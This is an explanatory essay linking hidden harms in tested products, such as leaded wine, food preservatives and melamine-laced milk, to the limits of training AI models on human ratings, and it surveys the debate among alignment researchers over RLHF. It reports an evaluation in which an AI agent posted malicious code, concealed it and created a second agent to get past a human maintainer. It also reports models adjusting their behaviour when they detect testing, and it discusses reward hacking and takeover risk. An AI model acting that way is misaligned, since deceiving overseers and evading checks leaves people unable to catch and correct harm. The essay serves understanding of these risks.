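# Products that passed their tests and did hidden harm, and what they teach about training AI on human ratings

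## How products and AI models are tuned to a test

Manufacturers test food, fuels and medicines and adjust them until the results are good. Some products that did well on the tests of their day later injured people in ways those tests could not detect. Developers of AI models such as ChatGPT similarly collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people rate highly, and the raters also miss some things. Writers on AI disagree about how much the product cases teach about training on ratings. The answer depends partly on how a product passed its test and still did harm, which can happen in several quite different ways.

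### Tests and tuning

Here, a test is any measurement someone uses to decide whether to keep, sell or change a product. Examples include a chemist's assay, a taster's opinion and a person's rating of an AI model's answer. People rely on tests because the quality they care about is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. A baker wants bread that does customers no harm even after forty years of eating it, but can only measure how high the loaf rises and whether people like it that morning.

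Tuning to a test means changing a product, or choosing among versions of it, so that it scores better. For example, a baker might vary the flour and the oven temperature, ask customers which loaf they prefer, and repeat the process starting from the winner, without needing to know why it won. Tuning usually improves the product, since loaves that people like tend to be better bread. But the baker selects only for what the test measures, so the loaf's other properties may change without anyone noticing.

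A hidden harm can get into a tested product by gaming, by selection error or as an incidental hazard.

Gaming a test means exploiting a flaw in it to raise the score without providing the quality it is meant to measure. A helmet maker would be gaming a test if it learned that the inspector strikes only the crown and then thinned the shell everywhere else.

Selection error occurs when someone picks the best-scoring candidate, because doing so favours candidates that the test overrates. It can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a confectioner might have tasters rank forty glazes and sell the winner, when nobody involved knows that its extra sweetness comes from a poisonous salt.

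An incidental hazard is a danger in a product that the test does not cover and that arises for reasons unrelated to the test. For example, a kettle could pass a test of how fast it boils while the paint on its handle gives off a harmful vapour.

The glaze and the kettle differ in what would happen to the score if the maker removed the harm. Without the poisonous salt, the glaze would be less sweet and rank lower, so the tasting pushed the confectioner towards using it. Repainting the kettle would not affect its boiling time. The kettle would have been just as dangerous without the test, and more trials of boiling speed would not change the danger. The helmet case depends on the maker knowing where the inspector would strike.

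Selection error grows with the number of candidates. If each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently in bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is error. The best of ten candidates has an error about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 2.3. Its true quality is above average by the same amount, so picking the winner generally improves quality. Errors from poisons don't follow this pattern, though, and a single one can outweigh every gain in taste.

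### Qualities that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality for themselves. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot be sure of even after using them.

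The term has since acquired two meanings. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) applies it to services such as car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether all the work was needed. Other economists use it for qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a farmer grew the food organically or a crew caught the tuna without harming dolphins. Hidden harms fit the second meaning, so here a credence quality is one that a buyer or user cannot judge even after using the product.

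Most products have qualities of more than one kind. Dulleck and colleagues list petrol as an "ordinary" good, one whose characteristics are well known. That is fair for how it powers an engine. But the effect of the exhaust on people who breathe it is a credence quality, and a driver can buy petrol for a lifetime without learning anything about it.

A check that prevents one kind of fraud can encourage another. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs afterwards but cannot observe the repair. A dishonest mechanic does the small repair and charges for the big one, because actually doing the big one would only add to the costs. If the customer can ask for the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer charge for work that wasn't done. A mechanic who wants to cheat then has a reason to do unnecessary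 work instead, whenever that is more profitable.

Competition does not reliably help either. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experimental market for credence goods with 936 participants. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless the rules required sellers to provide sufficient quality. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. The experiment used the car-repair sense of the term, so it is only indirect evidence about contaminants in food or fuel.

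A larger difference between this literature and the historical cases is what the seller knows. In the economists' models, the seller knows something the buyer does not and chooses whether to take advantage of it. With an unknown hazard, nobody, including the manufacturer, had identified how the product could cause harm when it went on sale, so penalties for dishonest sellers do not reveal the hazard.

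### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

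Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control theory. Developers usually begin by showing the model many questions with good answers, so it learns to respond in the right form. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the three steps that follow: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the AI model. In practice, developers repeat these three steps.

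**Collecting feedback.** A rater sees a question and two answers and marks the better one. Recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one, and with this method developers don't have to write rules defining a good answer.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is a second model, usually a language model itself, that takes in an answer and returns a number, r. Developers assume that the raters' choices follow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

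chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also sets out. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the probabilities the same, because the formula uses only the differences. Developers can therefore use the comparisons to rank answers, but not to establish that any answer is good enough.

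**Optimising the AI model.** The AI model now produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the AI model towards answers with higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's new probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty on drift. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores for very different ones are less reliable. Lambert says RLHF needs such restraints because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective."

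In RLHF, the rater is the test, and the model is tuned to it. Casper and colleagues trace the method to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they want. The theory has trouble with credence qualities, because a choice reveals nothing about a difference the chooser could not detect. Raters are in some respects worse placed than shoppers. They typically judge an answer without acting on it, so they may be unable to judge even an experience quality, such as whether advice works. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) adds that raters judge examples of harm out of context and may not know of harms that researchers have already documented.

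Developers no longer rely on people alone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe how an AI model can do the rating. The model receives instructions, perhaps a few worked examples, and a pair of texts to compare, and its stated preference replaces a person's. They cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human rating. In one version, the AI company Anthropic instructs the model to choose the less harmful response and to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful, a limitation the formula shares. AI raters can also make factual errors.

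For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code. Lambert calls training on such checks the newest part of the process and expects developers to keep increasing the computing power they use for it. These checks do not reward a wrong answer for sounding right. But they are still tests, and code that passes every trial run may contain a security hole that none of the runs would expose.

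### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to make garlic oil. Answer A is warm and thorough, and says the oil will keep for months in a bottle beside the stove. Answer B curtly says to keep the oil in the fridge and throw it away after four days. The rater does not know that the bacterium that causes botulism can grow in garlic oil at room temperature, or that its toxin has no taste or smell.

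For example, A might have a visible merit of 3 and a hidden harm of −5, so that it is really worth −2, while B has a visible merit of 1 and no hidden harm, so that it is worth 1. If raters respond to visible merit according to the formula, about 88 in 100 will prefer A. Because the hidden harm doesn't affect their choices, a reward model fitted to those choices will put A ahead by 2, and we can set the rewards at 3 for A and 1 for B.

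Before training, the AI model gives each answer half the time. With only two possible answers, the best solution can be calculated exactly, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(2/β).

| | Share of answer A | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Heavy penalty (β = 4) | 62% | 2.24 | −0.87 |
| Moderate penalty (β = 1) | 88% | 2.76 | −1.64 |
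| Light penalty (β = 0.5) | 98% | 2.96 | −1.95 |

Training favours the harmful answer at every setting, and the reward rises as the true value falls. A heavier penalty limits the damage only by keeping the model near its original mix of answers. More raters of the same kind would not help, because ten thousand clicks would measure the lead of 2 more precisely but still provide no information about botulism.

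The result depends on which answer contains the harm. If it were in B instead of A, the same training with β = 1 would raise the average true value from −0.5 to about 2.2, making the model safer by luck. If hidden harms were equally common in attractive and unattractive answers, tuning would on average neither favour nor avoid them, and they would be incidental hazards. The garlic case is a selection error because the harm is connected to A's appeal. Storing the garlic for months is part of that appeal and also gives the bacteria time to grow, so correcting the storage advice would reduce A's lead.

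It is harder to say whether tuning to a test could count as gaming for an AI model than for a helmet maker. Casper and colleagues write that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate well, for instance by sounding confident when they are wrong. But the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, so a confident tone can spread through a model's answers even if nothing inside the model represents that this tone misleads raters.

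## Three views of what the historical cases teach about AI

Some writers who compare AI models with past products think that training on ratings hides the harms that raters miss. Others expect ordinary use to reveal those harms in time for developers to fix them. Historians and public health researchers who have studied the products themselves often conclude that somebody knew about the harm, or could easily have found out, and that companies and regulators failed to act.

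### Training on ratings hides the harms that raters miss

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argues in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that safety researchers should worry about the futures in which iterative design fails. Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. Wentworth accepts that it works in most technical fields. His reason for worrying about the failures is that humanity probably survives if iterative design also works for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

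In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms lists five problems from Wentworth's essay that could make iterative design fail. An AI system's abilities might jump so suddenly that its makers have to get the design right on the first try. A system might behave well only in order to deceive the people watching it. Rewarding answers that look good might reward hiding problems. People might not know what to look for. And where the goal is something like understanding, persuasion may score just as well on the available measurements. Sudden jumps and deliberate deception are peculiar to AI, but the other three problems could also arise in a trade like baking.

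To show how rewards conceal problems, Wentworth imagines a software executive who knows little about programming and thinks the company's product shows too many error messages. The executive rewards the engineers for reducing the number of messages. They fix some of the bugs, but for others they only remove the message. If the product has 100 bugs, each with its own message, and the engineers fix 60, remove the messages for 30 and leave 10 alone, the executive sees 90% fewer messages. But the number of bugs has fallen by only 60%, and three-quarters of the remaining bugs now give no warning.

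Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. Raters mark down the faults they see, so training removes some faults and favours answers whose other faults they miss. He accepts that the model improves, but objects that developers can only work on faults they can see, so each round of training leaves them with less evidence to work from in the next. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as with the garlic oil.

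Another of Wentworth's examples involves no mistaken rating. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people could build in a garage. The design works, its owner publishes the plans, and cheap, clean power spreads around the world. Nobody has thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have correctly answered that it could. Wentworth doubts that the obvious remedy, asking an AI system which questions to ask, would be enough. If people cannot check the system's reasons for calling a design safe, the right question does not help them, and acting on bad advice once might end the chance to correct anything.

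Time can also hide a harm, and for this Wentworth turns to leaded petrol, whose damage no short test could show.

Three years before Wentworth, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described a broader version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observes that trial and error can achieve any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaigner can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because the campaigner can't quickly check whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to lower reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search through huge numbers of strategies for those that score well on a measurement. Christiano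 expects institutions to go on steering by measurements such as profit while these gradually diverge from what people want.

In the comments under *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano applies this to human ratings. He writes that developers could probably stop AI systems from killing people by training them to act in ways likely to produce videos that people would rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and people would need to understand facts too complicated for them to grasp in order to recognise the problem. His median expectation at the time was still that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

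By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as people being no more able to stop AI systems than one person is to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects the warning with ratings, reporting that Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a high score, which a model can get without helping anyone.

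Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its assignment. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent concealed what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. The episode is good evidence that a model can work around a human check, but weaker evidence that training on ratings caused the behaviour. It is also weaker evidence that such behaviour usually goes unseen, since people found out about it in this case.

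Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and that the same methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, because developers will not get a second attempt.

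The book also cites past risks that people played down, "from leaded petrol to Chornobyl", in words quoted by the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). In an online supplement, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares add Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Because both companies are still giants, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that competition weeds out firms that cut corners. But both hazards were known. Volkswagen was gaming the test, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, Boeing's managers knew about the flaws and downplayed them.

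### Trial and error finds and fixes most harms

Some people expect AI to follow the same pattern as cars. Carmakers crash prototypes, put a model on sale, hear about a few accidents, then recall the cars and change the design. People are hurt, but the faults usually become apparent while the damage is still limited. On this view, human ratings are one more source of feedback, useful despite their gaps.

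Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in the comments on Wentworth's essay that feedback fixes some problems and hides others. Wentworth had divided futures into those where iterative design works and those where it fails, which left no room for methods that partly help. Ngo proposed a continuous scale instead, with techniques like RLHF moving developers up it. The open question is whether those techniques can move developers far enough to be safe. In the software example, Ngo's case rests on the 60 repaired faults and Wentworth's on the 30 silent ones. Which group matters more depends on how serious the silent faults are.

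Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults whether or not alignment researchers work on RLHF. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and developers collect the bad cases and train them away. The research is worth doing only if it tips the balance. To put this in symbols, suppose that safety requires an amount of correction T, that ordinary engineering supplies an amount a, and that research on RLHF adds d. The research changes the outcome only if

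a < T ≤ a + d

If T is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width W that includes this interval, the chance of that is d/W. With d = 5 and W = 100, it is 5%.

Wentworth thinks the range is so wide that the chance is negligible. Ngo answered that even if such borderline cases made up 5% of possible worlds, they might still be the best to aim for, because effort changes little where safety is very easy or hopelessly hard. He also thought early research could enlarge d. Finding failures sooner helps people improve their techniques, and some methods, such as having AI models debate each other before a human judge, may work only if researchers have explored them well in advance.

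When pressed, Wentworth agreed that he was making a substantive claim about how likely each level of difficulty is. He put the probability that relying on iterative design fails for AGI close to 1. Ngo found that odd, because Wentworth's essay relied on Christiano's argument and Christiano thought the effect much less important. Christiano has since moved closer to Wentworth's view but still sees some value in better ratings. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and repairs to flawed rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

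Dave Lindbergh, another commenter, argued that societies have evolved fairly good ways of dealing with hidden problems. A company that becomes too dysfunctional loses customers to its rivals, a government loses elections, and the law intervenes in extreme cases. The organisation dies, usually long before it endangers outsiders, and its members join healthier ones. Another reader doubted that this would apply to an AI system, which might not consist of individuals with different aims. Credence qualities are also a difficulty, because customers leave only over faults they can detect. In a comment on Harms's post, Wentworth grants that market pressure can work when enough customers can recognise the problem.

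Harms himself defends a narrower claim, that nobody can yet know iteration will fail. He imagines a human-level AI called Yunna, running as up to thousands of copies. Yunna is roughly corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown in situations resembling its training. Its makers can read its reasoning, specialists examine its internal workings, and others set traps for it. Harms compares the makers to a teacher who wants to know whether a student has learned algebra. One right answer proves little, but the teacher gets more evidence each time the student does well on harder questions, on essays, or on an exam with the teacher out of the room.

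Wentworth thinks Harms overvalues such evidence. Training can select for output that sounds like honest self-examination, but not directly for the self-examination itself, which may be harder to do than to fake. In his experience, people who measure something convenient instead of what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement. The examination of Yunna's internal workings gives Harms a partial answer, because it doesn't depend on taking Yunna's output at face value. Wentworth also values such work because it could make hidden faults visible enough to fix.

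Harms's own numbers are not optimistic. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in abilities, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility really is. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. It could be anywhere from zero, if no future avoids all three dangers, to 30%, if every future that avoids the confusion also avoids the other two. Harms describes the estimate as thinking out loud and says that building a corrigible superintelligence in this way would be reckless. He argues against Wentworth's certainty but gives little reason to expect trial and error to succeed.

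Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more confident. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The delay gives people time to find faults. An AI system has to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. A system that followed instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. Since nobody can foresee every problem, they want policy to build resilience, society's capacity to limit damage and recover from it.

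Their case depends heavily on how fast AI develops and spreads. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Institutions that need years to learn from accidents would then have little chance to learn.

Developers have used a similar argument to justify releasing models gradually. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a series of increasingly capable releases lets the company learn from real use and gives society time to adapt. It also acknowledged that the risks of release might one day outweigh the benefits, and said its plans would then change. Another advantage of release is that users, unlike most raters, act on the answers they get.

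Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Ngo and Wentworth both expect training on ratings to produce models that look well behaved, so good behaviour under observation does not settle their dispute. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his lectures that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

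### Institutions failed to act on harms that were known or knowable

One reader of Wentworth's essay disputed his history, writing that the inventors of leaded petrol knew it was harmful and wanted the profits. Several historians and public health researchers have made similar arguments about a wide range of products. If they are right, a better test would have helped less than making someone act on existing results.

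Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician who studied the effects of lead on children, and David Gee, of the European Environment Agency, wrote about leaded petrol in the agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They stress that scientists gave warnings in the 1920s, when the fuel was new, and that industry then funded most of the research for decades. A 2001 volume with the same title traces warnings about asbestos back to an 1898 report by a British factory inspector. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

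The warning about asbestos was public, but *Deceit and Denial* (2002), by the public health historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, examines what companies kept to themselves. One of its main cases is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. By early 1973, American producers knew of Italian experiments in which rats developed cancer after breathing the gas at half the concentration that US rules then allowed in factories. The producers had agreed with European companies to keep the results confidential, and they did not give federal health officials the full findings. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. The experiments had correctly identified the danger, and the failure was in how the producers handled the results.

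David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later headed the US workplace safety agency, explains in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) how companies can delay action even when the evidence is public. They hire consultants to reanalyse unwelcome studies, point out the remaining uncertainties, and ask regulators to wait for more research. The title comes from a tobacco executive's 1969 memo. Every study of a disease leaves some uncertainty, so a regulator who insists on proof may wait indefinitely. Michaels also discusses vinyl chloride. When regulators cut the permitted exposure to one part per million, the industry predicted ruin, but it met the new limit quickly and at far lower cost than it had forecast.

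*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), an essay whose title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, extends this history to the technology industry. According to the essay, companies usually deny the harm first, then say that nobody knows enough to justify regulation, and finally say that customers will demand safe products if they want them. The essay argues mainly against the last claim. People comparing cars can judge the price and the styling, but not the chance that a suspension design will make the car roll over. Markets therefore handle hazards badly when detecting them takes expertise and years of data.

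Wentworth says nearly the same about markets, but he concludes that researchers need to make hidden faults visible. The essay instead calls for regulation and argues that anyone who would leave safety to the market should explain why this time is different. Its examples from technology are privacy, algorithmic transparency and the liability of online platforms. It does not discuss training on ratings, so its argument has to be extended to apply to RLHF.

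That step is easy to take for AI in general, because many of the warnings are public. Researchers, including some at the leading companies, have published long accounts of what can go wrong with RLHF. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%, while Anthropic continues to build more powerful models. In Gibbs's report, Christiano blames an attitude common in the industry, that "if I don't do this, someone else will". He wants developers to stop training bigger models until they have better means of slowing down. On this reading, the obstacle is competition between companies and countries, which better raters would not remove.

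But a particular fault in an AI model can be an unknown hazard even when everyone accepts that the model is risky. Vinyl chloride producers knew which substance was causing cancer in the rats, so they could have reduced their workers' exposure to it. No one can work out from Amodei's estimate which answers to block or which part of the training to change.

"Knowable" also covers several different failures. A company may conceal a result, as with vinyl chloride, and penalties for concealment could help. Officials may ignore a public warning, as with asbestos, and then someone needs the power and the duty to act on it. Or nobody may have run a test that would have shown the harm, and the remedy is to require that test before sale. Only this last failure resembles raters' blind spots. All three look more avoidable in hindsight than they were, because historians seldom write books about warnings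 that proved mistaken. The Guardian's reviewer raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Malthus's predictions of overpopulation.

### The factual questions that divide them

Case histories and experiments can help to answer most of the questions on which these writers part.

- Did tuning to the test bring the harm in? Wentworth's argument draws support from cases like the poisoned glaze, but not from cases like the kettle's paint.
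- Who knew about the hazard when the product went on sale? Evidence in company files or published research favours Markowitz, Rosner and Michaels.
- Would a test available at the time have caught the harm? If so, a rule requiring that test could have prevented it. If not, people could discover it only through use, and the outcome depended on how quickly they did so.
- How long did the harm stay hidden once the product was in use? Ngo, Lindbergh, and Narayanan and Kapoor all need feedback to arrive before the damage becomes too great. A harm that makes a common disease slightly more common is a hard case for them, because no individual victim can trace the cause.
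- How often do products that pass their tests turn out to be harmful? A handful of disasters among many thousands of safe products would favour trial and error. The same handful would be more worrying if people had looked closely at only a few products.
- What do people who rate AI answers fail to notice, and do they make the same mistakes consistently? Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, but shared blind spots do not.
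- When developers correct a fault they have found, how much of it do they remove and how much do they merely hide? This is the disagreement between Ngo and Wentworth in a form that an experiment can measure, provided the experimenters know about faults that the raters cannot see.
- Can monitoring after release, and regulators with the power to withdraw a product, find and stop the harms that earlier tests missed? The case for institutional reform depends on it. Wentworth would expect little from monitoring that relies on the same people who overlooked the fault in the first place.

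Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone would still be able to correct a superhuman AI system after its first serious failure. Product histories can't answer this question, because every harmful product of the past left people able to investigate it and take it off the market.

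## Adulterated food and whether tuning to a test creates the hazard

Sellers have altered food to please buyers and pass inspections for at least two thousand years, and some of it has poisoned people. In some cases, such as the confectioner's glaze, sellers used a poisonous ingredient because it helped the food do so, and in others the poison was incidental.

### Food judged by the senses

For most of history, people tested food by sight, smell and taste. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how winemakers in Roman times dipped lead plates into fermenting wine to counter the grapes' harshness. The lead formed lead acetate, or "sugar of lead", which tastes sweet. Drinkers noticed only the better taste, but Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, wrote that lead "makes the mind give way".

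In eighteenth-century Devon, lead poisoned cider drinkers for a different reason. An outbreak of colic came every autumn, and in 1768 the physician George Baker traced it to lead fittings in the millstones that crushed the apples. The lead may have sweetened the cider slightly, but the mill owners used it to hold their stones together and could have switched to another metal without losing customers. The lead in the cider was therefore an incidental hazard, whereas the winemakers used lead because drinkers judged wine by its taste, and removing it would have made the wine sour.

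Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, showed how common such additions had become in *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons* (1820). Cooks greened their pickles by boiling them with copper coins, and confectioners coloured sweets with compounds of lead and copper. Accum also described a Gloucester cheese that made people ill because it contained red lead. A druggist had bulked out vermilion with red lead, thinking the buyer wanted it for painting houses. The buyer, a dye merchant, used it to brighten some poor annatto, a vegetable dye, which a farmer then used to colour the cheese. The farmer added the dye because customers liked orange cheese, but nobody in the chain knowingly put lead into food.

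Chemists could detect lead and copper but struggled to tell one ground-up plant from another. Officials believed that no test could detect chicory in coffee until Arthur Hill Hassall, a London physician, recognised it under a microscope by the shape of its cells. In the early 1850s Hassall examined more than 2,000 samples of food and drink for the medical journal *The Lancet*, which printed the sellers' names and addresses. Parliament passed its first general law against adulteration in 1860. The microscope made one kind of cheating much riskier, but someone looking for chicory under a microscope would still have missed dissolved copper.

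### Harvey Wiley's trials

By the end of the nineteenth century, American food companies were selling to customers they never met. *The FDA At Work* (Hilts, 2006) lists some of the chemicals they used to make bad food look, smell and taste sound. Copper sulphate turned faded vegetables green again. Borax made smelly ham acceptable in a can. Smell had been a fairly good guide to whether ham was rotten, so a packer who used borax this way was gaming the buyer's test. Sodium benzoate stopped decaying tomatoes from rotting altogether, which preserved food but also let canners use worse tomatoes.

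Preservatives were sold under names such as Freezem and Preservaline without a list of ingredients, and food company owners told Congress that they had never asked what was in them. Most contained formaldehyde, sulphites, borax, salicylic acid or benzoic acid. Regulators now ban three of these five in food and restrict the other two.

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, suspected that many food preservatives were harmless and decided to test them. He recruited a dozen healthy young men through a newspaper advertisement and gave them all their meals in a converted basement mail room. Over several months, successive groups ate meals with preservatives and meals without them. The men had frequent medical examinations and carried jars to collect all their urine and stools. Reporters called them the Poison Squad. Quite a few fell ill on the higher doses, and Wiley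 began to doubt that companies should be free to sell chemicals before testing them.

Hilts calls the experiments scientifically flawed, and their design suggests why. The men knew they were eating suspect chemicals, and newspapers were calling the chemicals poison, so some may have felt ill because they expected to. Illness at a high dose also reveals little about the effect of a small one. Wiley had asked for robust men because he expected them to have the greatest resistance. Their illness was therefore a strong warning for children and invalids, who would have been only weakly reassured if the men had stayed well.

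A dozen people are also too few to reveal an uncommon harm. If a preservative injured one person in a hundred, the chance that a group of twelve would include anyone it injured is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

And a trial lasting months could not have revealed a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

### How melamine passed for protein

Laboratory tests can be easier to cheat than the senses. Buyers of milk and animal feed pay more for protein, and laboratories usually estimate it by a method that the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl developed in 1883. A strong acid breaks the sample down and releases its nitrogen, which the laboratory converts to ammonia and measures. As Scientific American's *Protein Pretense* explains, this works for unadulterated food because protein contains nitrogen, while fats and carbohydrates do not. The laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by a conversion factor. Watkins (2009),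 in *Melamine analysis at the forefront*, gives 6.25 for soybeans, and dairy chemists generally use 6.38:

apparent protein = 6.38 × nitrogen

Melamine is a white powder that manufacturers use in worktops, glues and plastics. It provides no nourishment, but it is about two-thirds nitrogen by mass, so one gram adds about 4.3 grams (6.38 × 0.667) to the protein reading.

For example, suppose a dealer has milk with 3.0 g of protein per 100 g and adds water until the mixture is only 80% milk. The protein falls to 2.4 g per 100 g, while the Chinese standard at the time required 2.95 g. Adding about 0.13 g of melamine per 100 g would make up the difference in the test reading. Some dealers added less. According to Beijing Review's *China Court Upholds Death Sentences in Milk Scandal* (2009), a court convicted Geng Jinping of selling more than 900 tonnes of milk containing 434 kg of melamine-laced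 powder. That is under half a gram per kilogram, which would have raised the reading by only about 0.2 percentage points even if the powder had been pure melamine.

Animal feed producers had been adding melamine for years. In *Filler in Animal Feed Is Open Secret in China* (Barboza and Barrionuevo, 2007), one feed seller said that each point of protein per ton cost about $1.20 with melamine and $6 with real protein. Sellers had previously used urea, another cheap, nitrogen-rich compound, but inspectors could easily detect it.

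Milk had a similar history, in which each new check stopped one form of cheating but rewarded suppliers who found another. Economic Observer's *The Path to Poison-Free Milk* (2008) reports that dairies adopted the nitrogen test mainly to catch suppliers who watered their milk. Some farmers responded by adding urea, which raised the nitrogen reading. Li Jie, who ran the laboratory of a dairy company in north-eastern China, had long opposed grading milk by this test because it encouraged such cheating. Melamine later served the same purpose as urea.

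Prices and regulations added to the pressure to cheat. KPBS's *Chinese Milk Worker* (2008) quotes Jiang Weisuo, who ran a milk collection station and refused to doctor the milk. Jiang got very low prices while competitors who cheated got high ones, and complained to the dairy and then to officials in 2005 and 2006 with little effect. Another operator said that dairies deducted money when protein was too low. Rules on infant formula had also become stricter after a 2004 scandal in which 13 babies died from formula made of starch and sugar. The International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) argues that the new requirements gave manufacturers a reason to fake expensive protein.

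The nitrogen test is almost certainly why people added melamine to milk, because the chemical had no other use there. But dealers would still have had a reason to water milk if nobody had tested it, and the deaths in 2004 show how dangerous formula with too little nourishment could be. The test replaced one hazard with another, so the case is a reason to use a better test rather than none.

### The victims and the discovery

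The first known victims were pets. In March 2007 American officials found melamine in pet food made with Chinese wheat gluten, and makers recalled 60 million packages. Thousands of cats and dogs may have fallen ill. IFT's *Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein* notes that the industry by then knew how melamine could pass for protein but did not realise that other high-protein ingredients were just as vulnerable.

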